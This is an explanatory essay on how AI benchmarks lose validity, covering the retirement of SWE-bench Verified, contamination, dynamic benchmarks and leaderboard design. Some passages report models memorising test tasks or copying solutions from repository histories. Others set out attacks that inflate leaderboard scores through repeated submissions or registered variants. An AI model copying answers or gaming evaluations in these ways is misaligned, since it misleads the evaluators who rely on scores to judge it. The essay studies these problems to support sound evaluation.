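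Preparing for a benchmark can also teach a model the subject being tested. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded MBPP exercises, its score rose by 7 percentage points on unseen MBPP exercises and by 12 on HumanEval, a separate programming test. The model had apparently learned something about programming that was useful outside MBPP.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare preparing for a benchmark to training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the conditions. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to prepare in general.

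A model that practises on thousands of school mathematics problems is really learning to solve such problems, but the practice is much weaker support for the claim that it reasons better about unfamiliar subjects. Developers might make a very useful model by having it practise every common task, but it could still do poorly on a customer's uncommon task.

### What a loss of validity would look like

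An analyst needs results from successive generations of models on the same published and private questions to show that a benchmark has lost validity. A single drop in scores on new questions is not enough, because those questions may be harder or the score may never have been a good measure. In the invented example with *p* = 0.6, the published and private scores would start equal and be 31 percentage points apart after four generations.

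The table shows how to read some possible patterns, assuming that the differences are too large to be due to chance and that scores on the private and control tests have room to rise.

| Pattern over several generations | What it implies for levels | What it implies for rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Every model does worse on new questions by a similar, steady amount | Scores don't carry over directly, perhaps because the new questions are harder | Rankings remain useful |
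| Published scores rise but scores on new questions do not | The gains are benchmark-specific | Rankings are unreliable if developers prepared unequally |
| Scores on old and new questions rise but a good control benchmark does not | Scores describe skill at this type of question, but not the broader ability | Rankings are valid only for this type of question |
| Equal preparation changes the order of models | Equal preparation can't settle this | The old order partly reflected preparation |
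| Scores on new questions and the control rise, but results at work do not | Scores may measure the tested ability but not usefulness at work | Rankings need a separate check against work |

Published rankings would lose all validity if tau between published scores and a trustworthy outside measure fell to about zero, even among models with clearly different scores. A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 would be serious, but the published ranking would still order three quarters of model pairs correctly.

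## Allowing for benchmarks being revised and replaced

A fixed point is where scores would settle if the loop kept working the same way. But evaluators correct answer keys, write new questions, or abandon one test and recommend another. Each change alters the rule that turns one score into the next, so a fixed point calculated for the old rule may no longer apply.

### A new test in the illustration

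In the invented example with *p* = 0.6, the score settles at the ceiling of 0.95, of which 0.62 comes from capability and 0.33 from benchmark-specific skill. Suppose an evaluator then releases a new version of the same difficulty, on which the old benchmark-specific skill doesn't help. The same models now score 0.62. Developers close the gap as before, with 40% of the gain coming from capability, and the score returns to 0.95. Scores start at 0.752 on the next version and at 0.831 on the one after that.

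| Version | Opening score | Final score | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.752 |
| 3 | 0.752 | 0.95 | 0.831 |
| 4 | 0.831 | 0.95 | 0.879 |

The final scores are all the same, while the opening scores equal the models' capability at the time. If *c*ᵥ is capability when version *v* comes out, then

*L* − *c*ᵥ₊₁ = *p*(*L* − *c*ᵥ)

This loop has multiplier *p*, so capability approaches the ceiling as long as part of each score gain reflects real capability. On an unchanged test, nothing corrected a shift from capability to benchmark-specific skill. When tests are replaced, a loss of 0.10 in capability lowers the next version's opening score by 0.10, and developers recover 0.04 of that 0.10 before the following version.

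Capability grows faster when benchmarks are replaced more often. If every generation of models faced a new version, capability would reach 0.81 after six generations, compared with 0.62 on a single test. This assumes developers work harder when they see a larger gap. If their progress depends only on computing power, a new test reveals existing capability but does not increase it.

Opening scores can mislead too. If a third of the benchmark-specific skill carried over from version 1, perhaps because the format stayed the same, version 2 would open at 0.73 and overstate capability by 0.11. A harder version 2 would open lower even if nobody had prepared for version 1.

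### School scores after a change of test

American school districts have changed tests many times, and researchers have studied what happened to the scores. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) examined third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban district that published each school's results. The district used one commercial test until 1986 and another from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

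The scores are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national median for pupils in the seventh month of third grade, and each 0.1 is one month of schooling. The table gives the median school's result in each case.

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

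Mathematics scores fell by more than half a school year when the test changed, and recovered within three years. Part of the fall came from the new test's tougher norms (the national results that define an average pupil), which were collected seven years after the old test's. When the researchers rescored the old test against newer norms, its results dropped by only a month or two, so norms probably explain less than half of the fall.

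Norms can't explain the last column, because the researchers compared 1986 and 1990 on the same test with the same norms. The district's mathematics score fell by four months on a test it no longer prepared for. Against the newer norms, the 1990 result on the old test was 3.7, the same as the first score on the new test in 1987. Pupils taking an unfamiliar test in 1990 therefore did no better than pupils had in 1987, while scores on the familiar test rose by six months. The two tests' scales differ, so the match could be partly luck, but it suggests that little of the rise came from better general mathematical ability.

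Reading scores, by contrast, fell by eight months and then hardly rose, so they do not automatically return to their old level. In 1990 the middle school scored about the same in reading on the new test as on the old test with newer norms, as one would expect if the district had gained little skill specific to the new test.

### The dispute over inflated scores

Phelps, in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, objects that the study doesn't identify the district or the tests, and blames inflated scores on lax security instead of high stakes. His title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. In 1987 John Cannell, a West Virginia physician, reported that pupils in every state were scoring above the national average on elementary school tests. Schools often ran these tests themselves, and staff could see the questions beforehand or reuse them every year. Phelps also finds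 inflation was greatest in states with traditionally low scores, whether or not they had a high-stakes testing programme.

Koretz and colleagues had promised the district confidentiality, and another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared being identified. They also ran a check that bears on Phelps's explanation. A few weeks after the district's own testing, they gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the same test, with different questions. If teachers had leaked the questions or allowed extra time, scores should have dropped, but the two sets of scores differed by no more than one month. Practice from taking the first test could have hidden a small drop.

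The researchers also wrote a test covering the same content with other types of question, such as open-ended ones, and adjusted its scale for difficulty using pupils elsewhere. Pupils in the district scored seven months lower on it in mathematics and three months lower in reading. In AI benchmark terms, this district's pattern resembles training on the test task more than contamination, although Phelps may well be right about cheating in other places.

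The disagreement is partly about what counts as high stakes. Phelps uses the term only for tests with consequences set by law or regulation, such as whether a pupil graduates, and by that definition all but one of Cannell's tests had low stakes. The researchers he criticises also counted newspaper rankings as high stakes. Publicity is a large part of what is at stake in an AI benchmark, so score inflation on school tests whose only stakes were publicity would make the two more closely comparable.

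The profession has largely accepted that accountability can inflate scores. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a chapter in the field's main handbook, Ho and Polikoff (2025) list inflation among the common unintended consequences. They also accept that evidence that a test is valid under low stakes is not enough once people use the test to hold schools accountable.

It is less certain that scores always follow the same cycle. Hoff (2000) reported that they start low, rise quickly for a couple of years, level off and then gradually decline, a pattern Koretz called "pretty much universal". But Education Week's *Report Roundup* (2009) describes a study of 55 series of state results, each at least six years long, in which only 15 levelled off, 21 rose steadily and 19 zigzagged upwards. The researchers suggested that states had begun to use fresh questions more often. That would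 fit the illustration, in which new questions keep exposing a gap. However, rising scores on a state's own test don't show how much pupils learned.

*Assessments and Accountability (Condensed version)* (Linn, 2001) recommends a new test every year, equated to the previous one. Equating means putting two tests on the same scale, so that a drop in scores doesn't merely reflect harder questions. Linn acknowledges that yearly equating is expensive. AI evaluators rarely equate benchmarks, which makes opening scores on successive ones hard to compare.

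### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a revision of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that gives a model a real bug report or request from a public software project and asks for a code change that passes the project's tests. Some of the original tests rejected correct solutions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI and the original benchmark's makers kept 500. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original tasks. The revision raised the score of an unchanged model, mainly by removing tasks it could not reasonably have solved.

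OpenAI warned at the release that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks. Developers still made the score a standard part of their announcements. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the score also appeared in sales presentations and companies' AI adoption plans.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty tasks. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned.

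The second reason is contamination. The earlier finding that leading models could reproduce parts of the benchmark came from a test in which another model questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks over 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which release of the software had introduced it.

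The audit allows a rough estimate of the ceiling. About 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty, so the highest honest score would be 83.6% if nobody could solve those and all the others were sound. The best published score had risen from GPT-4o's 33.2% to 74.9% in a year, and then to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. Measured against 100%, progress had slowed sharply, since developers closed 62% of the gap in that year and 24% of the remainder in the next six months. Measured against 83.6%, they closed 83% and then 69%, which is a slightly faster rate because the second period was half as long. Most of the apparent slowdown may therefore have come from the faulty tasks.

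OpenAI's conclusion that further gains no longer reflected meaningful improvement goes somewhat beyond this evidence. The audit shows that the remaining failures were poor evidence of what models couldn't do, and that models remembered some tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the last 6 points gained came from memory and how much from better programming. The 31 nearly impossible tasks alone are worth 6.2 points, so memory could have mattered a good deal. OpenAI published no labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra points out, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores with the faulty tasks excluded.

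### The successors

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place, and withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. By then the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% were unsolvable.

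These figures make a score of 80.3% suspicious. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete fixes, which human reviewers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. But the reviewers found other faults in about a quarter of the benchmark, which would put the ceiling near 75%. The independent audit implies a ceiling between 76% and 85%. Models may have guessed some unstated requirements, but some had also copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because of this copying.

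Neither benchmark disappeared immediately. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed". Ganhotra found that OpenAI included a note about memorisation with the Pro score in its April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5, and that Anthropic added a similar note to its scores for Claude Opus 4.7. Pro's makers have since released the repaired second version described earlier. Developers are also turning to their own unpublished tests. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on OpenAI's internal "Expert-SWE", against 68.5% for its predecessor, but outsiders can't check either figure.

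Private code from real companies is another source of new tasks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) reports that the best model solved 38.8% of its tasks. The fall from about 80% on the older tests may only mean that the new tasks are harder. With only ten tasks, the standard error would be about 15 percentage points if a given model either always or never solved each one.

### Building a test from models' failures

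Evaluators can revise a benchmark continually, before it stops being useful, by adding cases that current models get wrong. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, study whether this keeps producing better models. In each round, developers train a model on the current collection of cases, and people then find cases it gets wrong and add them as a new batch. At the end, the models from all rounds vote on each answer.

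If training were perfect, no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, because those mistakes would be in its training data. No two models would then fail on the same case, and a majority vote among three models would always be right.

Suppose instead that each model may get up to a share ε of its collection wrong. (This ε is unrelated to the sensitivity in performative prediction.) If the first collection represents all the cases of interest, the first model fails on at most ε of them. Its failures make up half of the second collection, so the second model can fail on at most 2ε of those failures. Both models therefore fail on at most 2ε² of all cases. By the same reasoning, the third and first models both fail on at most 3ε² of cases, and the third and second on at most 6ε². The vote is wrong only where at least two models fail, which is at most 11ε² of cases. With ε = 0.01, this is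 0.11%, while one model alone could fail on 1%.

Further rounds may bring no more improvement, because each new batch makes the earlier ones a smaller part of the collection. With ε = 0.05 and twenty equal batches, a model could get an entire batch wrong and still meet its target, so later models can fail on examples that earlier ones got right. Shirali and colleagues prove that the vote's error can remain at ε²/8 or more, however many rounds there are and however developers weight the batches.

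This is a worst case, so the researchers also simulated the process on a set of small photographs and a set of sentence pairs. They kept only examples that an earlier model had answered correctly, which made a perfect score possible. The error still levelled off above zero.

A layered design reduces error further by collecting the mistakes that remain after the models vote. Developers run three rounds and combine the models, and people collect the combined model's failures. Developers then run three more rounds with those failures included, and repeat the process once more to produce a third combined model. The first combined model fails on a share of order ε². The second can repeat only a share of order ε of those failures, so both fail on a share of order ε³. A final vote among the three combined models has an error of that order. This takes nine rounds of training and data collection,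 and a third layer would take 27. Shirali and colleagues knew of no dynamic benchmark that had run for more than 20 rounds.

Mislabelled cases are a further problem because no model can reliably get randomly labelled cases right. They keep turning up among the failures and eventually fill a substantial part of the collection. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, 59.4% of the tasks that o3 had trouble with were faulty, although those faulty tasks were only about 16% of the whole benchmark. If evaluators had built a successor from o3's failures without checking them, most of its tasks would have been faulty.

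The theorem concerns the accuracy of a vote among successive models, and it assumes that each collection keeps the old failures. Competing developers, however, publish separate scores, and in the illustration each version consists of fresh tasks of the same kind while capability continues to improve. The theorem therefore does not predict that published scores will stall after a benchmark's third revision.

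### Soros's boom and bust

Soros describes a market bubble as a real trend combined with a misconception about it. In a property boom, the trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that property values don't depend on how easily people can borrow. For a coding benchmark, the trend would be real improvement in models' programming ability, and the misconception would be that a score means the same thing no matter how much developers prepare for the test.

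| Stage in Soros's sequence | SWE-bench Verified | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A trend begins before people recognise it | Models were already improving on the original SWE-bench | Poorly, since developers were following those scores |
| Recognition reinforces the trend | Developers adopted the test, and the best scores went from about 33% to 75% in a year | Well, if publicity contributed to the rise |
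| A setback tests people's belief, which survives and grows stronger | Warnings of contamination did not stop developers from reporting scores | Partly, since no fall in scores tested their belief |
| Expectations move further from reality | Scores rose by 6 more points, partly through memory and despite faulty tasks | Probably, though nobody measured the gap |
| People recognise the misconception | OpenAI published its audit | Well |
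| In a twilight period, people carry on without believing | Developers kept reporting coding scores with warnings about memorisation | Well |
| The trend reverses and a crash follows | OpenAI stopped reporting the score | Badly, since scores did not fall |
| Prices partly recover | Scores climbed on SWE-bench Pro | Badly, since this was another test and the climb began before the audit |

The sequence fits benchmarks best where it describes beliefs. Soros illustrates the twilight period with a former head of Citigroup, who said the bank was still dancing because the music was still playing. Developers who publish a score with a warning that models may have memorised the answers are in much the same position, since they are still using a benchmark they have reason to doubt.

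The comparison with financial markets fits worst at the crash. Falling prices force investors who have borrowed money to sell, and their sales push prices down further. A low benchmark score has the opposite effect in the illustration, because it gives developers more to gain from the next model.

The school district's scores did fall suddenly, but this happened when officials changed the test, and the sources record no earlier loss of faith. Mathematics scores then recovered completely and reading scores hardly at all, whereas Soros expects a partial recovery.

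Soros says that negative feedback can end a boom at any stage and that the period of testing is optional. His sequence is therefore hard to refute with a few histories, because a rise that stops early also fits it. It is more useful as a list of things to check, such as whether people are still publishing a number they no longer trust.

### New methods and shared beliefs

Soros says little about why many people hold the same misconception at once. *Reflexivity unpacked* (2014), an article from the London School of Economics, argues that he largely ignores the role of shared stories and mental models. When people are uncertain, they copy each other, follow what others call best practice and try to guess what everyone else will think. Markets become unstable when too few people think differently enough to notice that something is wrong.

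SWE-bench Verified partly supports this. Its makers warned about contamination the day they released it, so the risk was already public. The test may have stayed in use because of a common belief that every serious coding model needed a score. But opinions differed. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, and other developers continued to report Verified scores after OpenAI had stopped.

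Shared beliefs also weaken the earlier argument that companies' separate decisions to drop a benchmark average out to a gradual decline. If all the companies follow the same leader or read the same audit, they may drop the benchmark at the same time, and that downward jump could remove the fixed point.

*Reflexivity unpacked* also stresses that innovation makes the future indeterminate, because nobody can list in advance the methods people will invent. An analyst can allow for known variation in *k* by trying a range of values, as in the earlier calculation with 0.2 to 0.6. But a new training method could take *k* outside any range based on past scores, and a new kind of test could change what the score measures.

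Soros limits his own theory in a similar way. He claims to identify trends without quantifying them, and changes of trend without dating them. An analyst can say a little more about a benchmark, because an audit of its tasks gives a numerical ceiling. In February 2026 an analyst could have put SWE-bench Verified's ceiling at about 84%, but could not have predicted from the same calculation that OpenAI would abandon the test that month, or that it would recommend the replacement for less than five months.

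## Choosing what an evaluator should publish

An evaluator can change the loop without changing the questions, because developers respond to what it publishes. The evaluator decides which tasks to reveal, how much detail to report about scores, and how to combine results from different tasks into a ranking. These decisions affect what developers gain by preparing for the test, and therefore how much capability the scores reflect once they settle.

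### Which tasks to reveal

No benchmark covers everything people want from a model. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) studies a game in which the evaluator knows about some useful tasks, the developer knows about others, and there may be tasks that neither has thought of. The evaluator announces how it will test, the developer trains the model with the highest expected score, and the evaluator runs the test. The benefit to people is the model's average performance over all useful tasks, weighted by how often they need each one.

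If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, skills outside the list don't raise the developer's score. Truong and colleagues prove that no such list can guarantee the best model for people if the evaluator doesn't know every task. The proof adds one unlisted task on which a different model does so well that its advantage there outweighs everything on the list. Contamination controls don't help, because the developer may be making real progress on every listed task while neglecting the rest.

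Suppose the evaluator instead keeps its list of tasks secret and scores the model on one chosen at random. The developer then does best by maximising the model's average performance, with each task weighted by how likely the developer thinks it is to come up.

In an invented example, people need mathematics, coding, writing and translation equally. The developer chooses a level for each skill, and the squares of the four levels must add up to 1, so specialising in one skill brings diminishing returns. The evaluator's list always contains only mathematics and coding.

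| What the developer expects | Mathematics | Coding | Writing | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding, from the published list | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Any of the four, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Any of the four, with chances of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Only coding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

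In the second and third rows the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test, and people benefit from its mistake. In the last row the developer guesses too narrowly, so secrecy leads it to build a worse model than it would have built for the published list. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to people is small when the developer's expectations are close to people's real needs. They think this condition is plausible because large developers are well informed and build many tests of their own.

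These gains come more from secrecy than from chance. If the evaluator drew at random from a published list, the developer would be rewarded only for what is on the list. A fixed secret list would work as well as a random draw in the first round, because the developer couldn't tell which one the evaluator was using.

### What repeated draws give away

The developer learns more about the list each time the evaluator tests a model and shows which tasks it used. In the repeated version of the game, the evaluator shows *n* tasks in each of *t* rounds, and there are *N* useful tasks in all. The developer starts with a correct idea of how much each task matters to people, and gives that idea as much weight as *N* observations. Its expectations after *t* rounds are a weighted average:

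*N*/(*nt* + *N*) × (original idea) + *nt*/(*nt* + *N*) × (how often each task has appeared)

The second weight limits how far the developer's expectations can drift from people's needs. If *B* is the most that the choice of model can change performance on any task, the loss to people is at most

4*B* × *nt*/(*nt* + *N*)

With 1,000 tasks and 10 shown per round, this limit is 0.04*B* after one round and 0.36*B* after ten. After about 33 rounds it exceeds *B*, the largest possible loss, and is no longer informative. Truong and colleagues describe the loss itself as approaching 4*B*, which is impossible. The formula is an upper limit on the harm, not a prediction of it. If the evaluator's list happened to match people's needs, developers could learn all of it and do no harm. A more careful version of the same proof replaces 4*B* with 2*B*, which makes the limit informative for 100 rounds.

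The limit also depends on the developer being slow to change its mind. A developer that gave its original idea the weight of only 100 observations would reach the same point after about three rounds.

Showing fewer tasks slows this learning but makes scores less precise. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the evaluator calculates each published score only from the tasks it shows, the trade-off for 1,000 tasks is roughly as follows.

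| Tasks shown per round | Rounds before the limit exceeds *B* | Standard error of a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 30 points |
| 10 | 33 | 9.5 points |
| 100 | 3 | 3 points |

Comparisons between models can be more precise than this if all of them take the same tasks, because an easy draw then helps everyone.

The evaluator can also keep changing its list. In the paper's account, it learns of missing skills from users' complaints, incident reports and its own reviews, and moves a share ρ of the test's weight towards them each round. Developers' old observations then go out of date. The paper suggests showing about

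*n* = σρ*N*/(√(ρ*N*) − σ)

tasks per round, where σ is the standard deviation of scores across tasks. An evaluator that corrects its list faster can show more of it.

### A simulation based on MMLU-Pro

Truong and colleagues tested these ideas with data from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They fitted a statistical model to the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions and found that eight underlying skills described the results adequately. From these questions they built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew about only 90 of them, which required four of the eight skills. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

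Publishing more of the 90 tasks did little to improve the other four skills, as the theory predicts. Under a secret draw, a developer that knew about all eight skills and could practise on enough tasks produced a model close to the best possible. Over 200 rounds with an unchanging list, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator showed more tasks. When the evaluator corrected its list by 10% or 20% a round, the loss rose at first and then fell.

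The formula for the number of tasks did less well. It gave about 10 tasks when ρ was 0.01, where the best number in the simulation was 3, and 12 when ρ was 0.1, where the best number was 34. According to the paper, costs barely changed over a wide range of task numbers in the second case, so a poor choice would have done little damage.

The experiment uses a simulated developer that behaves as the theory assumes, and no company trained a model for it. The results show that the argument works under a realistic mixture of skills, but they don't show that real developers would broaden their training. Real evaluators may also add benchmarks too slowly. HELM, a public set of tests run by Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to the paper, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds every year.

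### How much feedback to give

An evaluator could avoid noisy scores by testing every model on a large secret set and publishing only the results. But a developer that submits often enough can learn about the hidden answers from those results.

Suppose a secret test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a participant submits 100 sets of random guesses. The participant reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then answers each question by majority vote among the 100 sets. This submission will score about 60% on the test and 50% on new questions. With 1,000 sets of guesses, it would score about 79% on the test.

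*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a simple defence for machine-learning competitions. The evaluator reports a submission's score only if it beats the participant's best score so far by some minimum margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. With a margin of 1 percentage point, a participant can receive only about 100 new scores, however many times they submit, because scores can't rise above 100%. In the example, most sets of random guesses would produce no new information.

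Suppose a participant makes *k* submissions to a test of *n* questions (*n* no longer counts the tasks shown per round). Blum and Hardt prove that, under the Ladder, the error in the best reported score is at most of order (log(*k*)/*n*)^(1/3). If the evaluator reports every score, as is usual, the error can grow in proportion to √*k*. At that rate, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would multiply the error by ten, but it would raise the Ladder's limit by only about a quarter.

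The researchers also tried the rule on submissions to a real competition on the contest website Kaggle. The resulting leaderboard was very close to the original, so the rule did not obscure real progress. However, that competition had little overfitting for the rule to prevent.

The rule is weaker against a participant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer that tests many variants under different names, as some did on LM Arena, would have a similar advantage. The rule is useless if the questions and answers are public, because developers can score their own models as often as they like.

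In practice, repeated use of a test has often done less harm than theory allows. ImageNet's rankings held up through almost ten years of reuse. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that accuracy on new images also fell by 3 to 15% for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, but that differences between the old and new images explain most of the fall. Blum and Hardt suggested one reason for such results, which is that researchers who respond mainly to convincing improvements on the previous best are unintentionally following the Ladder's rule.

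### Why several rankings need a larger test

This explanation assumes there is only one "best". Many leaderboards now publish a separate score for each task, so users can decide which tasks matter to them. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that publishing separate scores can make a test much easier to exploit.

In an example from the paper, three models arrive one after another. Their results, converted into scores for mathematics and coding, are 90 and 10, then 60 and 60, then 10 and 90. For a user who weights the subjects equally, the second model takes the lead with an average of 60, against 50 for each of the others. For a user who cares only about coding, the third model takes the lead. Every model sets a record under some weighting, so an evaluator that reported only records would still report all three.

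Allouah and Duchi ask how many questions a test needs to report the best score accurately after *k* submissions, when each submission may depend on earlier results and users may choose any weighting of the criteria. The test needs on the order of log *k* questions if the number of criteria is fixed, but on the order of √*k* once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log *k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by ten. The theorem doesn't specify the multiple, so an evaluator can't use it to tell whether ten criteria, for example, are too many.

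The researchers then attacked saved results from four public leaderboards. They chose two models that made different mistakes and wrote random rules for sending each question to one model or the other. After submitting thousands of these combinations, they kept the rules that had received promising feedback and combined them by majority vote. They tested the attack with two kinds of feedback. One reported only new records for the overall score. The other gave task-by-task scores for every combination that no earlier submission had beaten on every task. They called a combination a "false winner" if it came first on the questions used for feedback but not on a separate set.

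| Leaderboard | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task-by-task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

None of the final combinations came first on the separate questions in any trial, so every victory was an illusion.

Announcing only which model is best and withholding all scores is a weak remedy. Allouah and Duchi prove that the test would still need to be of order √*k* when there are many criteria. Requiring a minimum improvement, as the Ladder does, is also weak. With a margin of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8.4% for overall records but only to 66.8% for task-by-task scores.

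Restricting the choice of weightings works better. If users can rank models on only one criterion at a time, the requirement reaches order √*k* only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. An evaluator could therefore publish a few fixed rankings, but none would suit users with unusual needs.

The attack used 32,768 submissions on three of the leaderboards and 2,048 on LiveBench, far more than any developer would make openly. Allouah and Duchi don't establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Their result is a good reason to distrust the argument that task-by-task leaderboards must be safe because single-score ones have been, but it isn't evidence that the leaders on current leaderboards are false winners.

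### How to combine results from different tasks

How a leaderboard combines results affects how much test preparation a developer needs to reach first place. Suppose a rival scores 80% on each of ten datasets and a developer's model scores 75%. If the developer can raise its score on any dataset to 100% by training on it, training on two will bring its average level with the rival's. If the leaderboard instead counts how many datasets each model wins, the developer needs to train on five to tie, because a win by 20 points counts no more than a win by one.

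In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) made this calculation for two real leaderboards. One covered 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, and the other covered 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. For each model, they found the smallest number of subjects or tasks that its developer would have to train on to reach first place. The table gives the median over all models.

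| Ranking rule | MMLU subjects needed | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 of 57 | 13 of 24 |
| Median score | 23 of 57 | 12 of 24 |
| Beating or matching every rival on at least half the tasks | 29 of 57 | 12 of 24 |
| Average win rate against all models | 44.5 of 57 | 22 of 24 |

Win rate is clearly the hardest rule for a typical model to exploit, but a typical model is far from the top, and developers whose models are already close to it have the most temptation to exploit the rule. When MMLU models were ranked by average score, three of the 22 could have reached first place by training on at most five subjects, compared with one when they were ranked by win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the corresponding numbers were about 44 and 22, and the head-to-head rule was slightly harder to exploit, with about 15.

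The study also proves that finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This gives an evaluator little protection, since ordinary software found the exact answer for both leaderboards. However, the calculations exaggerate the danger because they assume that training on a dataset raises its score to 100% and never harms performance elsewhere.

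Win rates have their own weakness because they depend on which other models are listed. Suppose model A beats model B on the first two of three datasets, and B wins on the third. B's developer then submits two weaker variants, which lose to B everywhere and beat A only on the third dataset. A now has six wins, three on each of the first two datasets. B has seven, two on each of those and three on the third, so it takes the lead although neither model has changed. Gordienko and colleagues report that HELM Capabilities adopted average scores in 2025 partly because of this dependence. An evaluator that uses win rates should therefore limit how many variants each developer can list.

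### Weighting tasks by how developers can respond

Most benchmarks give every question the same weight. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat the weights as a way to direct developers' effort. In their model, a developer dislikes risk and decides how much to invest after seeing the weights. For a test with one item, the best weight is

*v* = *xw*/(*x* + *rs*)

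Here *w* is how much people value better performance on the item, and *x* is how much improvement a given effort produces. The variance *s* is how unpredictable the result is, and *r* is how strongly the developer dislikes risk. With *w* and *r* both 1, an item that is easy to improve and predictable (*x* = 4, *s* = 1) gets a weight of 0.8, while one that is hard to improve and unpredictable (*x* = 1, *s* = 4) gets 0.2. If results were perfectly predictable, the weight would equal *w* however hard the item was to improve. With many items, *x* and *s* become matrices, because one kind of training can improve several items at once.

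Haupt and colleagues estimated these quantities for a standard collection of tests that includes MMLU and HellaSwag. They based the value of each item on a survey that asked 1,500 workers where they would welcome AI. By one of their two measures, only 6% of the collection's emphasis fell on activities where workers wanted both automation and help from AI. Fine-tuning on examples was the cheapest way to improve half of the items, and more pretraining was the cheapest for only 14%. Items in the pretraining group cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those in the fine-tuning group, so weighting all items equally would probably draw effort towards fine-tuning. HellaSwag results were much noisier than MMLU results, even after allowing for difficulty.

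The paper doesn't calculate a recommended set of weights. Its estimates come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, and workers are only one of the groups with a stake in AI.

A larger problem is that the formula treats every gain on an item as valuable. The items that take the least fine-tuning to improve may be those on which models most easily gain benchmark-specific skill, so an evaluator who used the formula with ordinary scores could reward test preparation. It would be safer to measure *x* as the improvement on fresh or control tasks after developers had trained for the item.

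### What secrecy costs

If an evaluator keeps its questions secret, outsiders cannot correct them. Outside auditors could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because many of its tasks were public. A secret test with as many faulty tasks would also have a low ceiling, but outsiders could not tell whether scores had levelled off because of the models' limits or errors in the answer key.

People also have to trust the evaluator. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, a separate position paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, discusses the conflict of interest at Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and also supplies training data to developers. If that data resembled the test questions, Scale AI's customers could gain an advantage without seeing the questions themselves. Private leaderboards may also give conflicting results, and outsiders can't examine the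 questions to find out why.

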